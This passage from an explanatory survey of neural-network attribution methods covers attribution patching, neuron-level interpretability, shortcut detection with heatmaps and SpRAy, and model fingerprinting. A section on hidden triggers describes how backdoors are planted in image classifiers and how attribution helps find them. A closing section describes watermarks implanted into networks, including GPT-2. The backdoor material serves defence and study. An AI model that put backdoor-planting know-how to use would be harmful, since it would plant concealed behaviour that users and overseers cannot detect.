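| Conductance, 100 steps | 459 | 256 | 1,083 s |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale throughout | 454 | 255 | 14 s |
| DeepLIFT, RevealCancel in the fully connected layers | 422 | 146 | 15 s |

RevealCancel cut the error by 43% in the second layer, and no other choice made much difference. Conductance did no better than a single gradient, which fits the earlier sign that saturation was rare in this network. The test was therefore unlikely to reveal conductance's main advantage. The running times also make conductance seem slower than it needs to be, since ten times as many steps only doubled the time, and Shrikumar and colleagues note that processing images in larger batches would make it faster. They still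 hesitate to recommend DeepLIFT in general because it can give different scores to networks that compute the same function.

### Attribution patching

For language models, researchers usually use a second prompt instead of the black image. In activation patching, they run the model on one prompt, replace a single component's activation with its value from the other prompt, and measure how the output changes. *AtP* (Kramár et al., 2024) pairs a prompt that gives the city as Barcelona and asks for the country with one that gives Beijing. If switching a neuron to its value from the Beijing prompt makes the model less confident in "Spain", the neuron helped produce that answer.

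This measures the effect of the swap exactly, but every swap needs its own run of the model. Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, has 2.7 billion neuron activations on a prompt of 1,024 tokens, counting each neuron once per token. Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed in 2022, estimates all the effects from one run on each prompt and one backward pass:

estimated effect = (activation on the second prompt − activation on the first) × gradient on the first

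Suppose a neuron's activation is 4 on the Barcelona prompt and 1 on the Beijing prompt, and the gradient of the "Spain" logit with respect to that activation is 0.5 on the Barcelona prompt. The estimated effect of replacing the Barcelona activation with the Beijing one is (1 − 4) × 0.5 = −1.5. The estimate is exact if the logit changes linearly with the activation.

Now suppose the neuron affects the logit only through a later ReLU, adding 0.5 × ReLU(a − 2) when its activation is a. The gradient at a = 4 is still 0.5, so the estimated change is still −1.5, but the real change is −1, because the neuron's contribution falls from 1 to 0. If we instead start from the Beijing prompt and insert the value 4, the gradient at a = 1 is 0, so the estimate is 0, although a real swap would raise the logit by 1.

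Kramár and colleagues found that such flat regions are a particular problem in attention layers, where the softmax often gives one token nearly all the weight. They also found that gradient estimates can miss an important component when its direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. For example, a neuron might raise the output by 10 directly and lower it by 9 through later layers, for a total effect of 1. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 1, the estimate is 0.

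### Repairing the estimates

AtP*, the improved version by Kramár and colleagues, deals with each problem separately. For attention, it calculates the new attention weights exactly and uses gradients only for the rest of the network, which adds less computation than two ordinary runs. For cancellation, it repeats the backward pass once per layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time, and averages the absolute values of the estimates. In the example, blocking the layer that carries the indirect effect reveals the direct effect of 10.

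Kramár and colleagues tested these methods on Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters. They checked components in order of estimated score and counted how many runs it took to find the ones with the largest real effects. Attribution patching clearly beat the alternatives they tried, and AtP* missed fewer components than attribution patching did. They didn't test how closely the estimates matched the sizes of the real effects. For neurons scored over many prompts, they recommend attribution patching over AtP*, since cancellation tends to vary from prompt to prompt.

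*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) introduces relevance patching (RelP), which keeps the change in activation but replaces the gradient with a multiplier from LRP. Like the older LRP rules for transformers, it treats attention weights and the divisors in normalisation layers as constants. The paper tests the method on indirect object identification, a common task in which a model must complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". For the outputs of MLP layers in GPT-2 Large, the correlation between estimated effects and those measured by real swaps over 100 pairs of prompts was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. RelP was also more accurate across the seven other models, with the largest gains for MLP outputs and for the running total that skip connections carry from layer to layer.

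This is a large improvement, but it applies to the output of a whole layer at each token. Kramár and colleagues expected gradients to work worse for whole layers than for single neurons, because the network's response is more likely to be nonlinear over a large swap. A correlation of 0.006 for layers therefore doesn't imply that attribution patching is equally useless for neurons.

Edge attribution patching scores the connections between components. It multiplies the change in one component's output by the gradient at the input of a later component. A variant called EAP-IG replaces the single gradient with an average over several blends of the two prompts, as Integrated Gradients does. Averaging corrects the estimate in the ReLU example above. Between activations of 1 and 4, the slope is 0 over a third of the range and 0.5 over the rest, which averages to 1/3. The estimate becomes −3 × 1/3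 = −1, the true effect. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) cites a finding by Maxime Méloux and others that EAP-IG is unstable when the prompts or settings change.

Zhang and Wang applied Integrated Gradients to individual internal components, mainly attention heads, and compared it with their own correction, which adds a term for curvature, the rate at which the slope changes. If the output is a² and a goes from 2 to 3, the starting slope of 4 gives an estimated change of 4, and the curvature term adds 1 to give the correct change of 5. The correction would not help in the ReLU example, because a ReLU is straight everywhere except at its corner, but most language models use smoother activation functions.

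The table shows the average error for the five components with the largest real effects, as a percentage of the full range of effects. The name task is the one with Mary and John. In the fact task, the second prompt has one token replaced at random.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | Integrated Gradients, 10 steps | Curvature correction, 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1% | 3.3% | 3.0% |
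| Qwen2.5-1.5B, names | 14.8% | 3.2% | 2.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8% | too slow | 3.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7% | 40.6% | 40.7% |
| Pythia-410M, facts | 68.7% | 63.9% | 64.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2% | too slow | 48.7% |

Both corrections remove nearly all the error on the name task but leave most of it on the fact task. This is odd because completeness guarantees that Integrated Gradients along the path of a single swap converges to the exact effect as the number of steps grows. Either ten steps were far too few, or the estimates and the swaps didn't measure quite the same thing. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama, integrating separately for each head would have taken about 25 GPU-days per task.

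These errors can change which components look important. In GPT-2, one attention head ranked 7th by its real effect but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimated the effect by a factor of 4.4. Zhang and Wang propose a warning score, the size of the curvature term divided by the size of the original estimate. On Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were that far off. The score is good enough for deciding which components to check with a real swap.

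Zhang and Wang found that the error in estimating a component's importance comes mostly from the network after the component, not from the component itself. Correcting for the curvature of a neuron's own activation function made the estimates much worse, with errors above 750%. For neurons measured after the activation function, even the full correction improved the estimates by only 2 to 7%. They attribute this to the network responding almost linearly to those values. Kramár and colleagues also measure neurons after the activation function for this reason.

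### Averaging scores over many inputs

A neuron's scores on many inputs need a summary before they can form part of a profile, and different summaries can reverse the ranking. Suppose three neurons make these contributions over 100 inputs:

| Neuron | Contributions | Mean | Mean absolute value | Share of inputs in the top 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +3 on 50 inputs, −3 on the other 50 | 0 | 3 | 99% |
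| B | +1 on every input | 1 | 1 | 0% |
| C | +50 on one input, 0 on the rest | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1% |

The last column ranks the neurons by the size of their contributions on each input and counts how often each neuron is among the top k, using the simplest case, k = 1.

Neuron A has a mean of 0 because its contributions cancel, although it matters more than B on every input. The mean shows the direction of a neuron's average effect and preserves completeness, so the mean conductances of a layer add up to the average change in output. The mean absolute value shows the average size of a neuron's effect, regardless of direction, but it also counts noise. If a useless neuron's score is wrong by +0.5 or −0.5 equally often, its mean is 0 but its mean absolute value is 0.5, as high as C's.

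The top-k share limits the influence of extreme cases such as C's single contribution of 50. However, a neuron's share also depends on the other neurons' contributions. Removing A from the network would raise B's share from 0 to 99% without any change in B.

Taking absolute values too late can also hide a neuron. If a researcher first adds up a filter's scores over all positions, positive and negative contributions within one image may cancel. Kramár and colleagues define a component's true importance as the absolute value of its average effect, but they average the absolute values of the estimates. Neuron A would have a true importance of 0 by their definition and an estimated importance of 3. They accept the mismatch because a real swap will reveal any neuron that the estimate overrated, but nobody checks the neurons it missed.

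Whether cancellation matters depends on the network. In the sentiment model, Dhamdhere and colleagues found that almost every filter contributed to only positive or only negative sentiment across about 4,000 sentences, so a plain mean would lose little. But if a neuron adds 3 for photographs of cats and subtracts 3 for photographs of dogs, a separate mean for each class shows its role better than any single number.

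### Is a neuron the right unit?

Scoring neurons only makes sense if a neuron does something a person can describe, and for several years most researchers doubted this. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023) argued that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding because many neurons respond to mixtures of unrelated inputs. For example, a well-known neuron in an image classifier responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, in which a network with more concepts than neurons spreads each concept over many neurons. Researchers therefore trained sparse autoencoders, separate networks that convert neuron activations into a larger set of features that are easier to interpret, and scored those features instead.

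Work since late 2025 has considerably weakened the case against using neurons as units of explanation. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that an explanation built from neurons needs no more units than one built from sparse autoencoder features. About 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model made its verbs agree with their subjects. *Literature Review*, a blogger's notes on the paper, credits part of the result to scoring neurons with RelP. If so, some of the earlier problems with neuron-based explanations may have come from poor attributions.

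In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, treats the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activations as separate "neuron poles". Cammarata estimates that about 90% of the poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, and another 7% or so have two related jobs. Many apparent mixtures turn out to be extensions of one idea. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself". The 90% figure comes from a preliminary audit, and Cammarata says it depends on how many weak activations one counts and what one regards as a single thing.

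Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B adds the name "John" on two unrelated prompts, one about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and one about the Gospel writer. The neuron seems muddled if we look only at when it activates, and an automated description of its activations didn't mention "John", but its contribution is the same both times. This is another reason to profile neurons by contribution rather than activation.

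The method has limits. The 1% figure covers only concepts that a neuron contributes at the same moment, so a neuron could still play different roles on different inputs. Shone and Dunlap also read the neurons' outputs with the J-lens, which averages gradients over many token positions. According to Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, some of those positions are noisy enough to corrupt the average. A neuron with a readable output may also not determine the model's answer by itself. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong, although most of those neurons represented related concepts.

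The companion study *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) used neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword search but worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons therefore carry usable information about whether text is harmful.

The number of neurons a profile must cover is less settled. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations they studied in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and the model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. This mainly shows that near-zero activations are safe to delete. The size of the remaining strong activations doesn't by itself show which ones matter for a particular output.

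That model sends each token through a few selected blocks of neurons, called experts, plus one shared block that is always on. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, points out that Tigges and colleagues left the shared block untouched. Including it raises the share of active neurons the model needs to keep its loss within the same limit from 7.8% to 12%. The reply also tested 23 models and found that larger ones need more neurons but a smaller share of their total. Across the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. The 100 neurons identified by Arora and colleagues control one narrow behaviour, so a short profile may be realistic for a single grammatical rule but not for everything a large model does.

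## Can attributions from many inputs reveal what a model relies on?

A single heatmap can show that a classifier recognised one photograph of a horse by the text in its corner, but not how often the classifier does this. That requires heatmaps of many photographs and a way to summarise them. The resulting profiles are mainly useful for finding shortcuts, features that predict the right answer in the training data but have no real connection to it. A model that relies on a shortcut can do well on test images from the same source but fail on images from elsewhere.

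### From heatmaps to a profile

Building a profile takes six steps, and each can distort the result:

1. Choose the inputs. If none of them contains the shortcut, the profile can't show it.
2. Compute the attributions for the same output on every input. Some methods miss features that others find.
3. Normalise the maps so that a few large ones don't dominate. As with Grad-CAM, rescaling hides how strong each response was.
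4. Align the maps so that each position means the same thing in all of them. Stretching and shrinking can move small features or blur them.
5. Average the maps or sort them into clusters. An average favours features that stay in one place.
6. Add, remove or alter the highlighted feature and check whether the output changes. The edit may introduce a new pattern that the model also responds to.

Averaging heatmaps can mislead even when each one is correct. Suppose each of 100 horse photographs has 10 units of relevance, all in one cell of a grid. In 20 photographs, that cell is the same corner, which contains a caption. In the other 80, it contains the horse, which appears equally often in each of eight non-corner cells. The corner averages 2 and each of the eight cells averages 1, so the corner looks most important even though it was relevant in only a fifth of the photographs. If the caption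 appeared equally often in all four corners, each corner would average only 0.5 and the caption would be easy to overlook.

Brain scans are easier to align than photographs. *Identifying Autism-Related Neurobiomarkers Using Hybrid Deep Learning Models* (Chen, 2025) used scans of 1,112 people from 17 research sites. Chen removed the skull from each scan, fitted the brain to a standard template, and trained a convolutional network to distinguish autistic people from others. When Chen subtracted one group's average Grad-CAM map from the other's, the strongest relevance was along the boundaries of the cortex. This could reflect anatomy, but skull removal and imperfect alignment can also leave traces at the edge of the brain, and the averaged map alone can't distinguish between these explanations. The maps also describe only the network, while a separate classifier made the final decision from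 the network's features.

### Spectral relevance analysis

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) introduced spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which sorts heatmaps into clusters. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions.

A deep neural network and a Fisher vector classifier were almost equally good at finding horses in PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs in 20 classes. A Fisher vector classifier is an older type of model that computes statistics of small image patches and passes them to a linear classifier. Average precision for horses was 81.60 for the network and 80.45 for the Fisher vector model.

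Heatmaps of single photographs had already differed between the two models. LRP placed most of the relevance on the horse and rider for the network, but for the Fisher vector model it sometimes placed most of the relevance on a small tag in the lower left corner naming the photograph's source. About a fifth of the horse photographs had this tag because they came from the same horse-themed website, and researchers had used the benchmark for almost a decade without noticing the tags.

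SpRAy looks for such patterns across a whole class. It computes an LRP heatmap for each photograph and shrinks it to a grid of 20 × 20 cells by adding up the relevance in each cell. It then links each heatmap to the few others most similar to it, and uses the links to work out how many separate groups there are. The links go into a matrix:

L = D − W

W contains a 1 for each linked pair and a 0 for each unlinked pair, and D lists each heatmap's number of links. Eigenvalues are numbers that one can calculate from any square matrix, and the number of zeros among the eigenvalues of L equals the number of groups with no links between them. For example, if four heatmaps form two linked pairs, the eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2 and 2, and the two zeros indicate two groups. Real groups usually overlap a little. If a weak link of strength 0.1 joins the two pairs, the eigenvalues become 0, 0.095, 2 and 2.1.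 Only one is exactly zero, but the large jump after the second, called an eigengap, still indicates two groups. Lapuschkin and colleagues used a rescaled version of L so that they could compare classes of different sizes.

SpRAy found four clusters in the Fisher vector model's horse heatmaps. In one, the relevance lay on a horse and rider, and in another it lay on hurdles and other surroundings typical of riding. The other two showed the source tag, one in portrait photographs and the other in landscape ones. The tag probably forms two clusters because reshaping the maps to a square moves it to different places. SpRAy groups heatmaps by where the relevance lies, so the number of clusters isn't necessarily the number of strategies.

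Clustering the photographs themselves grouped them by scene and colour, not by the tag, and clustering the network's heatmaps produced no tag group. The tag clusters therefore reflect the Fisher vector model, not just the photographs. But the horse example is more a check of SpRAy than a discovery, because the researchers already knew about the tag. The average heatmap for the class also showed the tag as a bright area in the bottom left corner.

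### Adding and removing the tag

To confirm the finding, Lapuschkin and colleagues edited the photographs. When they removed the tag from a horse photograph, the Fisher vector model no longer recognised the horse. The relevance in the corner disappeared and the rest of the heatmap stayed the same. The neural network's prediction hardly changed. They also added the tag to a picture of a sports car on a meadow, which the Fisher vector model then classified as a horse.

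The car test is the more convincing of the two. Removing a tag could lower the score by damaging the photograph in some other way, but the car picture contained no horse, so the tag must have caused the new prediction. These edits covered only a few pictures, but across the test set, the Fisher vector model also found a considerably larger share of the horses in tagged photographs than in untagged ones. The tag made little difference to the network.

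That kind of comparison can mislead without heatmaps. Both models also found horses more easily in photographs with hurdles, but according to the heatmaps, only the Fisher vector model relied on the hurdles. The network relied on the horses, which often faced the camera in mid-jump.

SpRAy also revealed a pattern in the neural network's heatmaps that the researchers had missed when they inspected heatmaps from all 20 classes by eye. A cluster of aeroplane photographs had strong relevance along the top and bottom edges. The network needed square inputs, so the researchers had padded each photograph by repeating the pixels along its border. For an aeroplane in flight, this usually adds plain blue bands.

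They tested this by replacing the padding. Mirroring the photograph, cropping it, or filling the bands with a random colour or noise all lowered the aeroplane score, and noise lowered it most. Adding sky-blue bands to photographs of other things raised the aeroplane score. The network still relied mainly on the aeroplanes themselves, but the profile revealed that it also used the padding, a shortcut nobody had suspected.

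### Comparing what two models rely on

Attributions can also show how two models differ, as long as both receive the same inputs. Lapuschkin and colleagues did this with networks learning to play Breakout, a video game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle at a wall of bricks. Good players dig a tunnel through the side of the wall so that the ball bounces around behind it. The researchers trained six networks and saved each one at 200 points during training. They gave every saved version the same 1,000 frames, recorded while a fully trained network played.

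Each object's relevance score is the average relevance of its pixels divided by the average over the whole frame, so a ball with a score of 5 has five times as much relevance per pixel as the frame overall. This normalisation was necessary because better-trained networks predict higher game scores, which makes all their relevance values larger. The ball became important first, then the paddle, and then the tunnel after about 40 to 50 rounds of training. The relevance scores therefore tracked a change in strategy. Plain gradient maps gave the tunnel no weight at any stage, so a profile built from them would not have shown this change.

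*TuringPAI*, a November 2026 study by the carmaker XPeng, compares two versions of a driving model. The full version passes all its visual tokens to a language model, while the compact version first condenses them into a smaller set. Both predict the car's path over the next six seconds, and their average position errors differ by no more than 1.2%. To check whether the compact version still used the important visual cues, XPeng's team applied Integrated Gradients to the planned path and compared the two versions' heatmaps for seven cameras. The paper shows seven scenes as examples.

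Attributions for both versions highlighted similar objects, including the car ahead, a cyclist, a pedestrian and a traffic light. The compact version's attributions tended to concentrate more on such objects and were weaker on sky, buildings and vegetation, though this varied between cameras. In one scene, its map also highlighted a vulnerable road user, such as a pedestrian or cyclist, who was less apparent in the full version's map.

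The XPeng team describe the comparison as qualitative and write only that this difference "may indicate an additional visual cue". They don't conclude that the compact version notices people better. They could test this by erasing the person from the image and checking whether the planned path changes more in the compact version, but the study doesn't report such a test. The more concentrated heatmaps also didn't come with safer driving overall. In simulation, 0.263% of frames were flagged for a collision with the compact version and 0.258% with the full one.

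### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether heatmaps can reveal a shortcut that the user isn't looking for. They planted shortcuts in three datasets: hand X-rays, knee X-rays, and photographs of dogs. For a model that estimated bone age from the hand X-rays, they added the hospital tag "MGH" to every image of a child before puberty. They trained other models on images with a striped pattern or a blurred background.

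They then checked that each model used its shortcut. They added the shortcut to images that the model had assigned to other classes, and scored the model by the fraction of these images it then assigned to the shortcut's class. Models that scored above 0.85 counted as relying on the shortcut, and models that scored below 0.1 for all three shortcuts counted as normal.

To compare heatmaps, they used a measure of visual similarity on which 0.2 to 0.4 is weak, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and anything above 0.75 is high. These are the results for the tag on hand X-rays:

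| Heatmaps compared | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut model on tagged images, and an ideal map of the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Normal model on tagged images, and the same ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Shortcut model and normal model, both on tagged images | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Shortcut model and normal model, both on untagged images | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

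In the first row, where the image contained the tag and the model relied on it, all four methods highlighted the tag fairly well. A radiologist who suspected that the model relied on hospital tags could have used these heatmaps to support the suspicion.

But the methods also highlighted the tag when the model ignored it, as the second row shows. In the dog photographs, the plain gradient map resembled the ideal map slightly more for the normal model (0.76) than for the shortcut model (0.71). A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence of a shortcut unless adding or removing the tag also changes the prediction.

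The last row represents a user who doesn't know about the tag and has only untagged images. Adebayo and colleagues reason that if the two models' heatmaps look alike, nothing will alert the user. This clearly applies to guided backpropagation, which scores 0.75. The other methods score below 0.4, so their heatmaps differ between the models. But the user normally has no shortcut-free model for comparison, and a difference on untagged images wouldn't point to a tag. Still, the low scores make the numerical case against these three methods less clear-cut than the paper's conclusion suggests.

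A model's reliance on background blur was harder to detect, and all the methods struggled to show it even when the researchers knew what to look for. Some shortcuts in medicine may be harder still. Adebayo and colleagues cite an earlier finding that a hip-fracture model relied on the type of scanner. A scanner can affect an entire image, so a heatmap may have no particular spot to highlight.

They also asked 200 people to rate, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely), whether they would recommend using a dog-breed classifier. About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers warned one group about possible shortcuts but not the other. Some participants saw SmoothGrad heatmaps, some saw the training images that had most influenced a prediction, and some saw results from TCAV, which measures how much a prediction depends on a user-defined concept. A control group saw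 only predictions.

| Explanation shown | Median for the shortcut model, no warning | Median for the shortcut model, with warning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 |

Heatmaps made people more cautious but didn't lead them to reject the model, even after a warning. Only the people who had both the warning and TCAV clearly rejected it.

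A shortcut is easier to find when the user already suspects it, because they can test for it. Adebayo and colleagues advise choosing inputs that contain the suspected feature and computing attributions for the class associated with it. The user can then compare the heatmap with the feature's known location, and add the feature to other images. Without a suspicion, the user has to notice an odd pattern among many heatmaps and guess what it means, and the available images may not contain the shortcut.

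These results conflict with SpRAy less than they seem to. Adebayo and colleagues cite Lapuschkin and colleagues' work as evidence in favour of explanations, but they didn't test clustering. Clustering exposed the aeroplane padding, a previously unknown shortcut, but the padding was present in the test photographs and always lay along their edges. SpRAy could not have found the source tag in a set of untagged horses, and it would probably struggle with a shortcut that appears in a different place each time. Someone must also look at each cluster and recognise what its members share.

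*Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models*, a review from January 2026, still presents SpRAy as a way to identify shortcuts. It pairs SpRAy with Class Artifact Compensation, a method for reducing a model's reliance on a shortcut after training. The review also describes counterfactual tests, which change one or a few factors, keep everything else constant and check whether the prediction changes. Adding the source tag to the car was a simple test of this kind. Image generators can make changes that would be difficult to make by hand, such as altering the apparent demographics of a brain scan.

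### Hidden triggers

In a backdoor attack, an attacker plants a shortcut in a network. The attacker trains the network to output a chosen class when an image contains a particular pattern, called the trigger, and to behave normally otherwise. Clean test images don't contain the trigger, so their heatmaps are unlikely to reveal it.

If a defender has some triggered images, attribution can help locate the trigger. *Defending against Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks* (2020) gave the same images to a clean network and a backdoored one. For the attacker's chosen class, the backdoored network's Grad-CAM map centred on the trigger. *AntidoteRT* (2022) instead subtracts the Grad-CAM++ heatmaps of correctly classified images from those of misclassified, triggered ones to isolate what is specific to the trigger. In its example, this left the bottom right corner, where the attacker had put a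 white patch.

The choice of method affects how many attacks a defence catches. *MISA* (2021) reports that switching to coarse maps such as Grad-CAM significantly lowered the share of triggered images it detected. In one example, the brightest part of the Grad-CAM map covered ordinary features and missed most of the trigger. Finer maps of the input pixels also had trouble with triggers that were large, in the middle of the image or spread across it, and they did not help with triggers that alter the whole picture, such as an Instagram filter. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) scores methods by how much of a planted trigger they recover, and SmoothGrad was among those that best located the important features.

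Akhtar and Jalwana (*Rethinking interpretation*, 2023) tried to find backdoor triggers without using any triggered images. Their method starts from a black image and repeatedly adjusts it, using gradients averaged over batches of 128 images, to form a single pattern that pushes images in general towards a chosen class. They tested it on three backdoored versions of VGG-16. In one, a Nike logo made the network classify any image as a castle, and the pattern for "castle" contained visible traces of the logo.

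This is promising, but Akhtar and Jalwana give no detection rate and didn't test invisible triggers. A defender wouldn't know which class the attacker had chosen, and checking all 1,000 ImageNet classes would take about 13 days on one graphics card, at about 19 minutes per pattern.

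## Do attributions identify a network or describe its behaviour?

Heatmaps differ between networks consistently enough for another network to tell them apart. *Saliency Maps Contain Network "Fingerprints"* (2022) tested this by computing heatmaps from several networks and training another network to identify which one each map came from. This worked for several attribution methods, and for both plain convolutional networks and ResNets. Some methods shared the same identifying patterns, or fingerprints, while others had their own. This may be partly because some methods involve higher-order derivatives, which measure how the gradient changes.

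These attributions identify a network, but they may contain no information about its behaviour. Suppose the way a primary network shrinks its feature maps leaves a faint grid in all its gradients. A secondary network could recognise the grid in any heatmap, whether the primary network relied on the dog, the leash or the lawn.

A network can be identified without heatmaps. Borji (2022), in *Logits are predictive of network type*, trained a classifier to tell which network had produced a given list of logits, and its accuracy was well above chance. The classifier did better on networks with random weights than on trained ones. A network with random weights has learned nothing about images, so identifying a network is no evidence that its fingerprint reflects learned behaviour.

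### Natural fingerprints as proof of ownership

Developers can use identity fingerprints to detect stolen copies of their models. Someone who steals a model can disguise it by fine-tuning (training it further on new data), by pruning (setting its smallest weights to zero), or by extraction (training a new network to imitate its answers). An ownership test has to recognise the disguised copy without flagging similar models that other people trained independently. Some tests use a natural fingerprint, which is a pattern the network already has, while others use a watermark, which the owner adds through extra training.

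*A Zest of LIME* (Jia, Chen and colleagues, 2022) introduced Zest, which builds a natural fingerprint from LIME, an attribution method that needs only the network's outputs. LIME divides an image into patches, hides random combinations of them, and records the output each time. It then fits a linear model that predicts the output from which patches are visible, and each patch's weight is its attribution. Zest does this for the same reference images on two networks, joins each network's weights into one long list, and computes the cosine distance between the lists. This distance depends only on the relative sizes of the weights, so the lists (3, 1) and (6, 2) have a distance of 0, while (3, 1) and (1, 3) have a distance of 0.4.

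In the software's documentation, Jia advises treating two models as related if their distance is smaller than a reference distance, an average over pairs of models. The result therefore depends on which models are included in that average. The survey *Deep Intellectual Property Protection* (2023) warns that fingerprinting methods in general are sensitive to the choice of threshold.

Architecture also affects the distance. Severi, Pearce and Oprea (2022), in *Bad Citrus*, applied Zest to 13 networks that classify small photographs, using 128 reference images and 1,000 altered copies of each. For nine of the ten networks from the DenseNet, ResNet and VGG families, the nearest network came from the same family. Those networks had different numbers of layers, so none was a copy of another. A short distance can therefore result from similar designs rather than copying.

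Xue, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *InFIP*, compare heatmaps directly. They use deep Taylor decomposition, a relative of LRP that approximates the output with a straight line from a nearby point where the output is zero. Each pixel's score is the gradient at that point times the pixel's distance from its value there. Xue and colleagues compute these heatmaps for 400 images on both networks and measure how similar they look, on a scale where 1 means identical. If the average is 0.85 or more, they conclude that one network is a copy of the other. These are some of their results on ImageNet photographs:

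| Network | Accuracy | Similarity to the original's heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, original | 73.8% | 1 |
| VGG-16, fine-tuned for 80 rounds | 83.7% | 0.999 |
| VGG-16, 60% of weights pruned | 63.0% | 0.981 |
| ResNet-18, original | 75.9% | 1 |
| ResNet-18, fine-tuned for 80 rounds | 75.2% | 0.896 |
| ResNet-18, 60% of weights pruned | 62.4% | 0.932 |

The test recognised every altered copy, which is what an owner wants. As a guide to behaviour, however, the similarity scores are poor. Fine-tuning raised VGG-16's accuracy by almost 10 percentage points, so about a tenth of its predictions must have changed, yet its heatmaps stayed practically the same. ResNet-18's accuracy hardly moved, and its heatmaps changed far more. (The accuracies after fine-tuning may be flattering, because the extra training used images from the test set, but the predictions changed all the same.)

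The evidence that the test avoids flagging innocent developers is weaker. The average similarity between VGG-16 and ResNet-18 was 0.731, which Xue and colleagues describe as "totally different" although it is not far below the threshold. Those two networks have different architectures, so a harder test would compare two ResNet-18s trained on the same photographs from different random starts. They report no such comparison.

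*ModelGiF* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2023) uses the same straight path as Integrated Gradients, from an all-zero image to a reference image. At each point on the path, the method records the sum of the gradients so far, which gives one curve per reference image. It then compares two networks by measuring the cosine distance between their curves along the whole path. Multiplying the end of a curve by the difference between the reference image and the all-zero image would give the Integrated Gradients scores. On two image datasets, the method separated all the stolen copies from unrelated models, though Song and colleagues concede that the benchmark isn't large or difficult enough for a thorough comparison. The method needs gradients, so the original model's owner must have access to the suspect model's internals.

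### Chosen targets and planted marks

A dishonest developer can manipulate an ownership test so that it wrongly identifies other people's models as copies. Shao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) did this in *FIT-Print* by altering the test images to make them very easy to classify. Any competent network gives confident, similar answers to such images, so unrelated networks look more like copies. On photographs of dogs, the average Zest distance between independent models fell from 0.177 to 0.114, compared with an average of 0.095 for real copies.

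FIT-Print prevents this by making the owner register a target beforehand, such as a small logo of 16 × 16 black and white squares. In the version based on LIME, the owner slightly changes the test images, but not the network, until the original network's attributions reproduce the logo, with positive scores for one colour and negative scores for the other. A verifier then computes the suspect network's attributions for these images and counts the squares that don't match, using a threshold of 31.6%. If each sign were a coin toss, a network would fall below this threshold less than once in a billion times, though similar networks may well agree more often than chance.

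Shao and colleagues compared several methods on 48 reused models and 144 pairings of a protected model with an independent one. The figures are the percentages that each method identified as copies:

| Suspect model | Zest | ModelGiF | FIT-Print with LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fine-tuned copy | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Pruned copy | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| Network extracted from the original's answers | 25% | 100% | 100% |
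| Copy transferred to a new task | not applicable | 100% | 100% |
| Independent model (false alarms) | 7.6% | 0% | 0% |

Zest missed six of the eight extracted networks. These networks imitate the original's answers but come from a new training run, so Zest's results may depend more on the training run than on the behaviour. Eight networks are too few to be sure, and some may have been poor imitations. The perfect scores also need some caution, because the "independent" models were altered copies of the other protected models, and each differed from the one under test in architecture, training images or both. Like *InFIP*, the experiment left out the hardest case, a network of the same design trained separately on the same data.

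*FIT-Print* changes the images without changing the network. In *Explanation as a Watermark*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) change the network instead. They fine-tune it with an additional penalty whenever its attributions on a few secret images fail to match a chosen pattern, such as the letters "AI". The network must still classify these images correctly, whereas older watermarks train a network to misclassify certain images.

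They planted marks of 64, 256 and 1,024 bits in ResNet-18 and recovered at least 98.9% of the bits each time. Accuracy usually fell by less than one percentage point, but the longest mark produced the largest drop, from 76.4% to 72.8% on ImageNet photographs. In GPT-2, an early language model, they recovered every bit of marks up to 128 bits. The longest of these raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 43.3 to 51.1 on Wikipedia text. This 18% increase is larger than a reader would expect from the word "harmless" in the paper's title.

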